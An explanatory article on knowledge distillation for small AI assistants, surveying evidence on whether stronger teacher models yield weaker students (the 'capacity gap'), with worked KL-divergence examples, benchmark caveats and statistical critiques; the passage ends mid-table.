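# Teacher choice for small assistants: when a stronger teacher model produces a weaker student

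## How a small assistant learns from a large one, and what "capacity gap" means

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually the smaller model, and developers often build small chat assistants this way. Several research groups have found that a student can end up worse after training on a much stronger teacher than after training on a middling one, so the best available model, though the obvious choice, may not be the best teacher. They call this effect the capacity gap. Researchers disagree about how much it should affect the choice of teacher, partly because "gap" can mean several different things.

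### From base model to assistant

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. Pre-training adjusts the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper.

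The remaining training, called post-training, is laborious. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes it for a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After pre-training on about 36 trillion tokens, the flagship models went through four more stages. The team first fine-tuned them on long worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The third stage taught the models to answer either with or without written reasoning. The fourth was another round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards for qualities including instruction following, helpfulness and tool use.

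The team trained its six smaller models, which run from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the outputs of the larger ones. This took about a tenth of the GPU hours that the four stages would have taken. The method needs a trained teacher, but one teacher can train many students. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists the usual reasons for wanting a small model: users can run it on their own machines and keep their data private, developers can update it more easily, and each answer costs less.

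### Three channels from teacher to student

The simplest channel is text. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to give those answers a higher probability. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it works the same way when people write the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training pushes down the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

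where $p_S$ is the student's probability for the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token to which the student already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6. So the training pulls hardest at the places where the teacher's wording is least like the student's own.

When problems have known solutions, developers usually discard the teacher's wrong answers first. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why reasoning is passed on mainly through text. Proprietary models often do not expose their token probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities are not directly comparable.

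When the probabilities are available, they carry more. A written answer contains only the tokens that the teacher happened to draw, whereas the second channel passes on the odds behind each draw. At every position the developer compares the teacher's whole distribution $p_T$ with the student's $p_S$, generally by KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two:

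$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Both sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, reverse KL by the student's.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the teacher and student have a vocabulary of three tokens and are completing "The best time to prune roses is early …". Also suppose the student is too limited to copy the teacher exactly and can produce only one of two approximations.

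| | spring | March | October | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Single-answer student | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student. The single-answer student gives "March" very little probability, while the teacher gives it almost half. That token alone adds $0.49 \times \log(0.49/0.02) \approx 1.57$ to the single-answer student's forward KL, before a small offset from "spring". If the student's probability for "March" fell to zero, forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL is lower for the single-answer student. "March" contributes almost nothing to it because the student gives that token so little probability, whereas "October", which the teacher all but rules out, adds about 1.02 to the spread-out student's reverse KL.

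This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL can leave a student of limited capacity with distributions that are too diffuse. In the toy case, that student wrongly recommends October three times in ten. The single-answer student avoids this error but loses variety.

SFT on a teacher's answers is closely related to minimizing forward KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the loss for matching a teacher's probabilities equals forward KL plus a constant. Training on sampled answers approximates the same objective with more noise. If the teacher gives "spring" and "March" about equal probability, each will appear in about half of a large set of samples, and the student will learn those proportions.

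Both channels ordinarily use text that the teacher wrote, which makes them off-policy distillation. This is a weakness because an assistant in use has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation its training didn't cover, and another mistake becomes more likely. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation learning: if a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert reaches, its total error over $T$ steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, so a text ten times as long can accumulate a hundred times the error.

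On-policy distillation, the third channel, trains the student on text that the student wrote. The student answers a prompt, and the developer uses the teacher only to compute the probability of each token in that answer. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, the penalty for a token is $\log p_S - \log p_T$, which is a single-sample estimate of the reverse KL. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.01 has a penalty of about 4.1, and a token to which both gave the same probability has a penalty of zero.

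The company illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from everything before it. Reinforcement learning would have given a single score for the whole attempt.

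The Qwen team used off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation. In a comparison limited to mathematics and code, the team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after the off-policy phase. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. On-policy distillation can also fail, because the teacher's scores can be misleading once the student's text has gone wrong.

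In distillation, the source of the training text and the direction of KL are separate choices, though people tend to speak as if on-policy meant reverse KL and off-policy meant forward KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on 8-billion-parameter teachers, using every combination of text source and KL direction at two learning rates. Average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71% and 73% under forward KL, whichever model wrote the text, but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL. If a study changes both the text source and the KL direction at once, its results can't show which one made the difference.

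### Three meanings of "gap"

Kajitsuka and colleagues describe the capacity gap as the empirical observation that distillation may give poor results when teacher and student differ substantially in capability. This description does not specify how to measure the difference, and the literature uses at least three quantities.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of the gap to look up. Qwen3-32B, for example, has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. But size has become a poor guide to what a teacher offers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on current practice, points out that many teachers at the leading labs are now the same size as their students. A lab trains several copies of one model, each to excel in a single field, then distills them all into one student. The parameter gap is then zero, even though the mathematics teacher may be well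 ahead of the student in mathematics.

Test scores are closer to what people mean by a stronger teacher, but the size of the gap depends on the test. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 97.0% for Qwen3-4B and 97.2% for Qwen3-32B when both write out their reasoning. On Arena-Hard, which compares open-ended answers to users' requests, the same models score 76.6 and 93.8. MATH-500 is too easy for both models to show a difference that users would notice.

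The remaining quantity is the distance between the two models' output distributions. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measure it with an overlap ratio, the share of each model's *k* most probable tokens that appears on both lists at each position in the student's text. They trained one student, the base model Qwen3-1.7B, with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers. The first was the ordinary Qwen3-4B assistant with its reasoning mode off, and the second was the 4-billion-parameter base model after reinforcement learning alone. The teachers had broadly comparable scores on competition mathematics, but the second overlapped more with the student from the start, and the student learned more from it. The two overlap ratios converged later in training, but the student trained with the second teacher still scored higher.

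Two teachers that differ greatly in size and scores can also have nearly the same effect on a student. In another experiment, the group used teachers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from one family, and the larger scored much better. The student was a version of the smaller teacher that reinforcement learning had already improved. On-policy distillation from either teacher brought its performance back down to about the same level. This evidence is limited to mathematics and a handful of models, but it is enough to show that the three quantities don't always change together.

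In a capacity-gap claim, "worse" means that a student taught by a strong teacher scores lower than the same student taught by a weaker one. Either student may still score above or below the pre-distillation baseline, which is the student's score before any training on a teacher's outputs. Kajitsuka and colleagues criticize earlier studies for leaving out the comparison with that baseline.

### How developers score the student

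Mathematics is popular in this research because it is easy to score: a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution. The main complication is that scores are noisy. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the Qwen team therefore had its models attempt every problem 64 times and averaged the results. These scores don't measure whether a model is pleasant to use, admits ignorance or refuses dangerous requests.

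To evaluate open-ended answers, researchers mostly rely on an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. The same kind of comparison can supply preference pairs for training a model towards the better answer. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 fixed instructions. In its 2024 design, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

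Judges favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a regression that separates the effects of the model, the difference in length and the instruction on each verdict. Setting the length effect to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which moved only between 41.9% and 51.6% in the same test. A student copies its teacher's length along with everything else, so when teachers are compared by raw win rate, the wordier one can come out ahead because of length alone. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) notes that length-controlled scores may still favor models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs, which would give a teacher related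 to the judge an advantage.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They selected 500 from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the tested model and a baseline on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the first position, and a statistical model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. The rankings track human votes closely. But the prompts are mostly technical problems, and Dubois and colleagues concede that the voters may weigh surface features more than factuality. A high score on either benchmark is decent evidence that a model is helpful, but weak evidence that it avoids claims it can't support or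 refuses sensibly.

### Three views of the capacity gap

According to the capacity view, a small student has too few parameters to reproduce what a much larger teacher does. If so, strengthening the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse, and a teacher between the student and the large teacher in size or strength is the better choice.

According to the compatibility view, the problem is a poor match between the teacher's outputs and those to which the student already assigns high probability. A large teacher can therefore work very well, and a small one badly, depending on how well its answers suit the student.

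Those who favor stronger teachers accept that the capacity gap exists but think it seldom determines which teacher to choose in practice. They think a developer should usually pick the better teacher, provided the developer keeps all of its correct answers and checks that the training helped at all.

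## The capacity view: a small student cannot fit a large teacher

On the capacity view, a large teacher makes distinctions that are too fine for a small student to learn. The student uses its few parameters on an imitation it can't complete, and would have done better copying a simpler teacher well. The idea predates chat assistants and comes from research on image classifiers, which take little enough compute that one group can train dozens of teachers and students.

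### Image classifiers

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, held the student fixed and varied the teacher. One student had 0.17 million parameters and sorted small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). It learned from the true labels and the teacher's probabilities for each class. The teachers were as deep as the student but wider. The table gives average error rates over repeated runs. In the last column, the teacher had trained for only 65 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 200.

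| Teacher parameters | Teacher's own error | Student's error | Student's error, teacher stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | | 8.75% | |
| 0.69 million | 6.27% | 7.61% | |
| 1.55 million | 5.34% | 7.68% | 7.50% |
| 2.74 million | 4.96% | 7.73% | 7.61% |
| 6.17 million | 4.53% | 7.93% | 7.59% |
| 10.96 million | 4.41% | 8.03% | 7.48% |

With fully trained teachers, the student gets steadily worse as the teacher gets better. Neighboring rows differ by less than the variation between runs, but the difference between the smallest and largest teachers is probably real. The student still does better with every teacher than with none, so on this dataset the gap between teacher and student removed only part of the benefit of distillation.

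The results were worse on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A student with 11.7 million parameters had an error of 30.24% when trained on labels alone. Teachers of 11.7, 21.8 and 25.6 million parameters raised that to 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. The first teacher was the same size as the student, so a difference in capacity can't be the whole explanation. Cho and Hariharan suspected that the student was too small to match the labels and the teacher at once. When they dropped the teacher partway through training and finished on labels alone, the errors fell to 29.01%, 29.16% and 29.35%. These were all better than with no teacher, but larger teachers still produced slightly worse students.

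Why would a student do worse with a better teacher? It might copy the teacher well and gain nothing from it, or it might be unable to copy the teacher at all. To find out, Cho and Hariharan counted how often student and teacher disagreed. For the 0.17-million-parameter student, disagreement on new images rose from 6.32% with the 1.55-million teacher to 7.01% with the 10.96-million one, and they concluded that the student lacked the capacity to mimic large teachers. But on the training images the figures were 1.70% and 1.69%. A student that is too small to represent its teacher should fail there too. This one matched both teachers equally well on images it had trained on and then generalized less well from the larger one, which is a different problem. (A second student, about twice the size, did disagree slightly more with its largest teacher on training images.)

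The early-stopping column is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the capacity view. The largest teacher has 64 times as many parameters as the student. When its training stopped early, its own error rose from 4.41% to 5.27%, but it went from the worst teacher in the table to the best, even though neither model had changed size. Cho and Hariharan explain this by arguing that a large network behaves like a small one when it has trained only briefly. If they are right, the relevant "capacity" is the complexity of what the teacher has learned, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

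*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) presents a different remedy, in which the large teacher is distilled into a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, which is then distilled into the student. With a ten-layer teacher and a two-layer student, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.16% without distillation, 72.57% with direct distillation and 73.51% through a four-layer assistant. In the same order, the figures were 41.09%, 44.57% and 44.92% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 65.20%, 66.60% and 67.36% on ImageNet, with another type of network. The best assistant tended to be halfway between teacher and student in accuracy rather than in number of layers. The paper reports that an assistant of any size helps, but in its own CIFAR-100 results an eight-layer assistant gave 44.28%, slightly below direct distillation.

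Cho and Hariharan had tried the same thing and found no benefit. Distilling their 10.96-million-parameter teacher into a 1.55-million-parameter network, and then distilling that network into the student, gave an error of 7.99%, against 8.03% for direct distillation. Using an ordinary 1.55-million-parameter teacher without the large one gave 7.68%. They found no benefit on ImageNet either, but the intermediate network there was the same size as the student, so that experiment hardly tests the idea.

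The two groups used different networks and measured success differently. Cho and Hariharan fixed the distillation settings in advance and averaged five runs on CIFAR-10. Mirzadeh and colleagues searched over settings for 120 trials and reported the highest test accuracy they found. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor assistants, but selecting settings by test accuracy makes a difference of a third of a percentage point hard to trust. Their larger gains, of almost a point, are more convincing.

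The two papers also seem to disagree about early stopping. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained six-layer teachers for 5, 10, 15 and 100 epochs and found that the more accurate teachers produced better students. In Cho and Hariharan's data, student error with the 1.55-million teacher fell from 8.09% after 35 epochs of teacher training to 7.50% after 65, then rose to 7.68% after 200. The results may be compatible, since Mirzadeh and colleagues may have seen only the part of the curve where more training helps.

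Each assistant in a chain also passes its mistakes to the next, which Son, Na and colleagues (2020) call an error avalanche in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants*. They had every network in the chain learn from all the larger ones, including the original teacher. On CIFAR-100, the two-layer student then reached 48.92% accuracy, against 45.14% for the ordinary chain. This suggests that a student can use a large teacher's outputs when it also has easier ones to learn from, since adding the ten-layer teacher's outputs should have hurt the student if they were simply too hard for it. Learning from several teachers at once may also have helped for other reasons.

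### The error decomposition

*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) brought the capacity view to language models. The paper uses BERT, an older kind of language model that labels text instead of writing it. BERT's large version scores 88.3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and its base version scores 86.7. Each version served as a teacher for students of three sizes. The six-layer student scored higher with the large teacher than with the base teacher (85.1 against 84.5), but the four-layer student scored slightly lower (83.2 against 83.4) and the three-layer student scored lower by a wider margin (82.0 against 82.5).

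The capacity view predicts this pattern, in which the larger teacher becomes the worse choice as the student shrinks. The group then gave the three-layer student extra parameters, only a fraction of which were active for any one token, and the large teacher became the better one again (83.1 against 82.6). The differences are small, but enlarging the student tests the capacity view about as directly as possible. Assistants helped here too, raising the four-layer student's score with the large teacher from 83.2 to 84.0.

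To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues split the student's error into parts. Let $R$ be the expected error of a model, $f$ the true function that everyone is trying to learn, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the student. Then

$$R(f_S) - R(f) = \big[R(f_T) - R(f)\big] + \big[R(f_S) - R(f_T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the teacher's shortfall from the truth and the second is the student's shortfall from the teacher. Statistical learning theory puts an upper limit on each:

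$$R(f_S) - R(f) \le \underbrace{\epsilon_T + O\!\left(\frac{|F_T|}{n}\right)}_{\text{teacher from truth}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_G + O\!\left(\frac{|F_S|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)}_{\text{student from teacher}}$$

The two $\epsilon$ terms are approximation errors, which remain even with unlimited data because the network can't represent its target exactly. The $O(\cdot)$ terms are estimation errors, which come from having only $n$ examples. They grow with the network's capacity $|F|$ and shrink with more data, at a rate that depends on $\alpha$, which is between ½ and 1.

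Zhang and colleagues set the estimation errors aside. A larger teacher can represent the truth better, so $\epsilon_T$ falls. It is also harder for the student to represent, so $\epsilon_G$ rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can choose between three teachers:

| Teacher's size relative to the student | $\epsilon_T$ | $\epsilon_G$ | Upper limit on the student's excess error | A possible actual value |
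|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 5 times | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 times | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Going from the smallest teacher to the middle one lowers teacher error by 0.10 and raises imitation error by only 0.04. Going from the middle teacher to the next larger one lowers teacher error by 0.04 but raises imitation error by 0.09, so the middle teacher has the lowest limit.

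The last column shows why this doesn't prove that the middle teacher is best. Every value is within the limit in its row, but the largest teacher produces the best student. An upper limit bounds only the worst case, so a teacher with a higher limit can still produce a better student. The limit itself is lowest in the middle only if $\epsilon_G$ eventually rises faster than $\epsilon_T$ falls. If $\epsilon_G$ in the example went from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.06, the largest teacher would also have the lowest limit.

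Zhang and colleagues also assume the derivation's most important premise, that the student's approximation error grows with the teacher's size. The inequality comes from Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), who used it in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* to study when learning from a teacher beats learning from labels. They define the student's approximation error with respect to the teacher, but they don't claim that it grows with the teacher's size. They also assume that the student learns only from the teacher, without labels, and that the teacher learns from data faster than the student does. Mirzadeh and colleagues use the same inequality to justify assistants, but they must assume that the approximation errors of two small steps add up to no more than that of one large step, which is close to assuming that assistants work.

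So the decomposition helps organize the question and suggests what to measure, but experiments have to answer it. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study a small mathematical model in which the true task depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that as this factor gets stronger, the student's error on the true task grows, but the student imitates the teacher exactly as well as before. When a student does badly, a developer should therefore also check how closely it matches the teacher. If it matches well, the problem is the teacher, and a bigger student won't help. Only a poor match suggests that the student lacks capacity, and even a poor match can have other causes, as with Cho and Hariharan's training images.

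### The "law of capacity gap"

If a middle-sized teacher is best, developers would like to know its size without trying them all. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), by the same first author, proposes a rule for this. The group used two families of language models as teachers, GPT-2 (140 million to 1.6 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). To make each student, they pruned a teacher, deleting the parts that contribute least to its predictions, and trained what was left on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and real web text.

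For a student of fixed size, performance first rose with the teacher's size, then leveled off, then fell. The best teacher's size $T^*$ followed a straight line in the student's size $S$:

$$T^* \approx 2.498\,S - 11.498$$

The group rounds this to $T^* \approx 2.5\,S$. The line fits almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9957$), but much of that fit comes from the study's design. The best students were consistently those that had lost about 60% of their teacher's parameters. A student that keeps 40% of the parameters has a teacher 2.5 times its size, so these pairs automatically fall close to a line with slope 2.5. The main finding is that removing about 60% worked best across two model families and different amounts of training data.

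The rule predicts that a 7-billion-parameter teacher suits a student of about 3 billion. To test this, the group made 3-billion students from three sizes of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, and trained each on 126 billion tokens. These are some of the students' scores, in percent:

| Teacher | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reading (DROP) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
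| 7 billion | 28.51 | 22.50 | 8.11 | 10.98 |
| 13 billion | 26.82 | 18.92 | 5.31 | 10.37 |
| 70 billion | 26.91 | 19.03 | 3.56 | 7.32 |

The 7-billion-parameter teacher wins on all four, as predicted. It was also the smallest teacher tested, so the result can't show whether a smaller one would have been worse. The students are weak, too. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

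A more serious objection is that the three students did not start out the same. Pruning a 7-billion-parameter model to 3 billion keeps about 43% of it, while pruning a 70-billion-parameter model to 3 billion keeps about 4%, which badly damages the network before distillation begins. The students of larger teachers may have done worse because the teacher was too complex to imitate or because pruning had removed too much, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues varied the pruning method and the results changed little, but every variant still made the student by pruning its teacher. A clean test would use the same 3-billion-parameter student, with the same starting weights, for all three teachers. It would also match the situation of most developers, who already have a small model and want to know which teacher to use.

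The same group also trained a student from LLaMA 3.1, a much stronger teacher with 8 billion parameters. This student beat the student of the 7-billion LLaMA 2 on every test, scoring 10.42% in school mathematics and 18.46% in programming. The student also inherited better weights, which may explain some of the gain, but the teacher's greater strength did no visible harm when its size stayed about the same. When the group put a 5-billion assistant between the 7-billion teacher and the 3-billion student, all six benchmark scores fell. By their own rule the student already had the right teacher, so this is weak evidence about whether an assistant could help with the 70-billion teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) later narrowed the rule, treating it as a special case that holds for teachers with a particular balance of size and training data.

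### From probabilities to written answers

All of this evidence comes from students trained to match a teacher's probabilities or internal features, but most small assistants learn from written answers. Kajitsuka and colleagues warn that capacity-gap analyses of probability matching don't carry over directly to this kind of training. In the paper on the law, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less when the student learns from text, because it doesn't have to reproduce a whole distribution at every token.

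A recent study of mathematics finds that student size still matters when the teaching is by text. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected solutions from a 72-billion and a 27-billion teacher. For each problem they picked either the solution that the student already found most probable or the one it found least probable, then trained students of five sizes on each set. After five epochs, they compared the two versions of each student on ten benchmarks:

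| Student | Better with probable solutions | Better with improbable solutions | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The smallest student did much worse with the harder material, scoring 44.4% on the MATH benchmark when trained on improbable solutions and 57.6% when trained on probable ones. In one example, it restated the question and then kept repeating a wrong answer, while the 7-billion-parameter student finished the solution.

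The trend is striking, but the students in the table differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter student was already specialized in mathematics, and the 4- and 8-billion students belong to a newer generation than the others, so better preparation may explain some of the apparent effect of capacity. Dang and colleagues also report the best of 20 checkpoints for each score, which inflates noisy results. They varied the solutions rather than the teachers, so their finding supports a modest version of the capacity view, in which small students have trouble with unfamiliar answers, whoever wrote them.

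The first well-known assistant trained with an intermediate teacher was Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (*Orca*, 2023) trained it on about five million answers from ChatGPT and then on one million from the stronger GPT-4. They started with ChatGPT to narrow the capacity gap and because its answers were cheaper and faster to collect. Later papers, such as *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), develop the approach into full curricula that move from weaker to stronger teachers.

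The evidence that this stage of Orca's training helped is a single comparison. A version trained only on the million GPT-4 answers scored about 4.5 points lower, on average, on questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. But that version had seen one-sixth as many answers. Five million extra examples would probably have helped no matter which model wrote them, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from ChatGPT being the weaker teacher. A fair test would replace the ChatGPT answers with GPT-4 answers to the same five million prompts. If the capacity view is right, that student should do worse than Orca, despite having the better teacher throughout. Even without that test, Orca is good evidence that a developer who can't afford more answers from the best model should add cheaper ones from a weaker model, at least for exam questions.

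## The case for shorter and simpler teacher outputs

A developer who thinks the training answers are too hard for a small student can make them easier by collecting shorter solutions or using a smaller teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. Students of up to 3 billion parameters generally did better with the easier answers, while larger students generally did better with the harder ones.

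### Ten students and two comparisons

The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the group kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

The first comparison varied the length of the reasoning traces, the written steps before the final answer. The short traces came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant that works through a problem once. The long ones came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that tries an approach, checks it and often starts again. Both teachers have 32 billion parameters, so teacher size can't explain any difference between the two columns below. Each score is an average, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

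| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Effect of long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.4 | 28.6 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.9 | 48.7 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.6 | 50.0 | +5.4 |
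| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 74.9 | 75.3 | +0.4 |

The difference changes sign between students with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The second comparison used two ordinary Qwen2.5 assistants as teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 with the small teacher and 16.9 with the large one, while larger students tended to do better with the large teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues use the term "small model learnability gap" for both effects.

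A later re-run of the experiment added pre-distillation baselines and equal numbers of training updates.

### How many problems make a difference

The five benchmarks count equally in the average but differ greatly in size. AMC 2023, an American school competition, has only 40 problems, so each correct answer adds 2.5 points to its score, compared with 3.3 on AIME 2024. One more correct answer therefore raises the five-benchmark average by 0.5 points on AMC or 0.67 on AIME. The 70-billion student's gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the effect of one AMC problem, and three contest problems could account for the 7-billion student's gain of 1.7.

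To estimate the effect of chance, suppose a mid-sized student solves 16 of the 40 AMC problems and 3 of the 30 AIME problems. The standard errors (the typical size of chance variation) are then about 7.7 points on AMC and 5.5 on AIME. Together, these two contests give the five-benchmark average a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference between two such students a standard error of about 2.7. The figure for the difference is somewhat too high because both students face the same problems and will tend to fail the same ones, but it is also too low because it leaves out the other three benchmarks and any variation between training runs.

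By that measure, the losses of the two 3-billion-parameter students and the gains of the 7- and 70-billion students are too small to rely on. The gains of the 8- and 14-billion students are borderline, and the 8-billion student's gain may partly reflect a poor score with short traces, which was lower than the 3-billion Llama's. The results for the 1.5- and 32-billion students are well beyond chance.

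Chance matters less for the weakest student because it can't solve many contest problems. If it gets 4 right on AMC and 1 on AIME, the standard error of a difference falls to about 1.6 points. The 4.7 points it loses with long traces are then nearly three standard errors, which is convincing. The 3.5 points it loses with the large teacher are about two standard errors, which is suggestive, but the result would need repeating.

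The overall pattern is more trustworthy than most of the individual rows. If long traces were equally likely to help or hurt each student, all ten students would fall on the expected sides of a cutoff chosen in advance about once in a thousand times. If the cutoff were chosen after seeing the results, the chance would be closer to one in a hundred. The students shared training sets and tests, however, so they aren't ten independent trials. It is reasonable to believe that long traces suited the large students better than the small ones, but the data don't show exactly where the crossover is, because the students nearest to it have some of the smallest differences.

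### Mixing easy and hard examples

Li, Yue and colleagues proposed Mix Distillation, which still gives small students some difficult material by combining one part difficult data with four parts easy data. In Mix-Long, a fifth of the examples have long traces and the rest have short ones. In Mix-Large, a fifth come from the large teacher and the rest from the small one. The student still trains by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the method takes fewer resources than rewriting a strong teacher's traces to suit the student.

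They report that the mixtures beat either kind of data alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored more than 8 points higher on both MATH and AMC when trained on Mix-Long than when trained on long traces alone. With Mix-Large, it scored more than 7 points higher on MATH, AMC and AIME than with the large teacher's data alone. The MATH gains are substantial, since 8 points is 40 problems even on the short, 500-problem version of the test. On AMC, 8 points is only about three problems, and on AIME, 7 points is about two.

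These comparisons also overstate the method's benefit, because they compare each mixture with data that the group already considered unsuitable for small students. A comparison with easy data alone is more useful. This student's average was already 3.1 points higher with short traces than with long ones, so part of Mix-Long's advantage probably comes from removing most of the long traces. Including the difficult fifth of the data is justified only if the mixture beats the short traces by more than a few contest problems.

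### How finely to divide the steps

Long traces contain more words than short ones, but also more checking, more false starts and sometimes smaller steps. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) focused on step size in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write six versions of each solution, from the bare essentials (level 1) to a full account of every sub-step (level 6), and trained seven small students on each level. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for five of the students on two of the seven tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life).

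| Student | GSM8K, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 | CommonsenseQA, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.1 billion | 11.3 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 18.2 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 36.8 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 49.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 59.6 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

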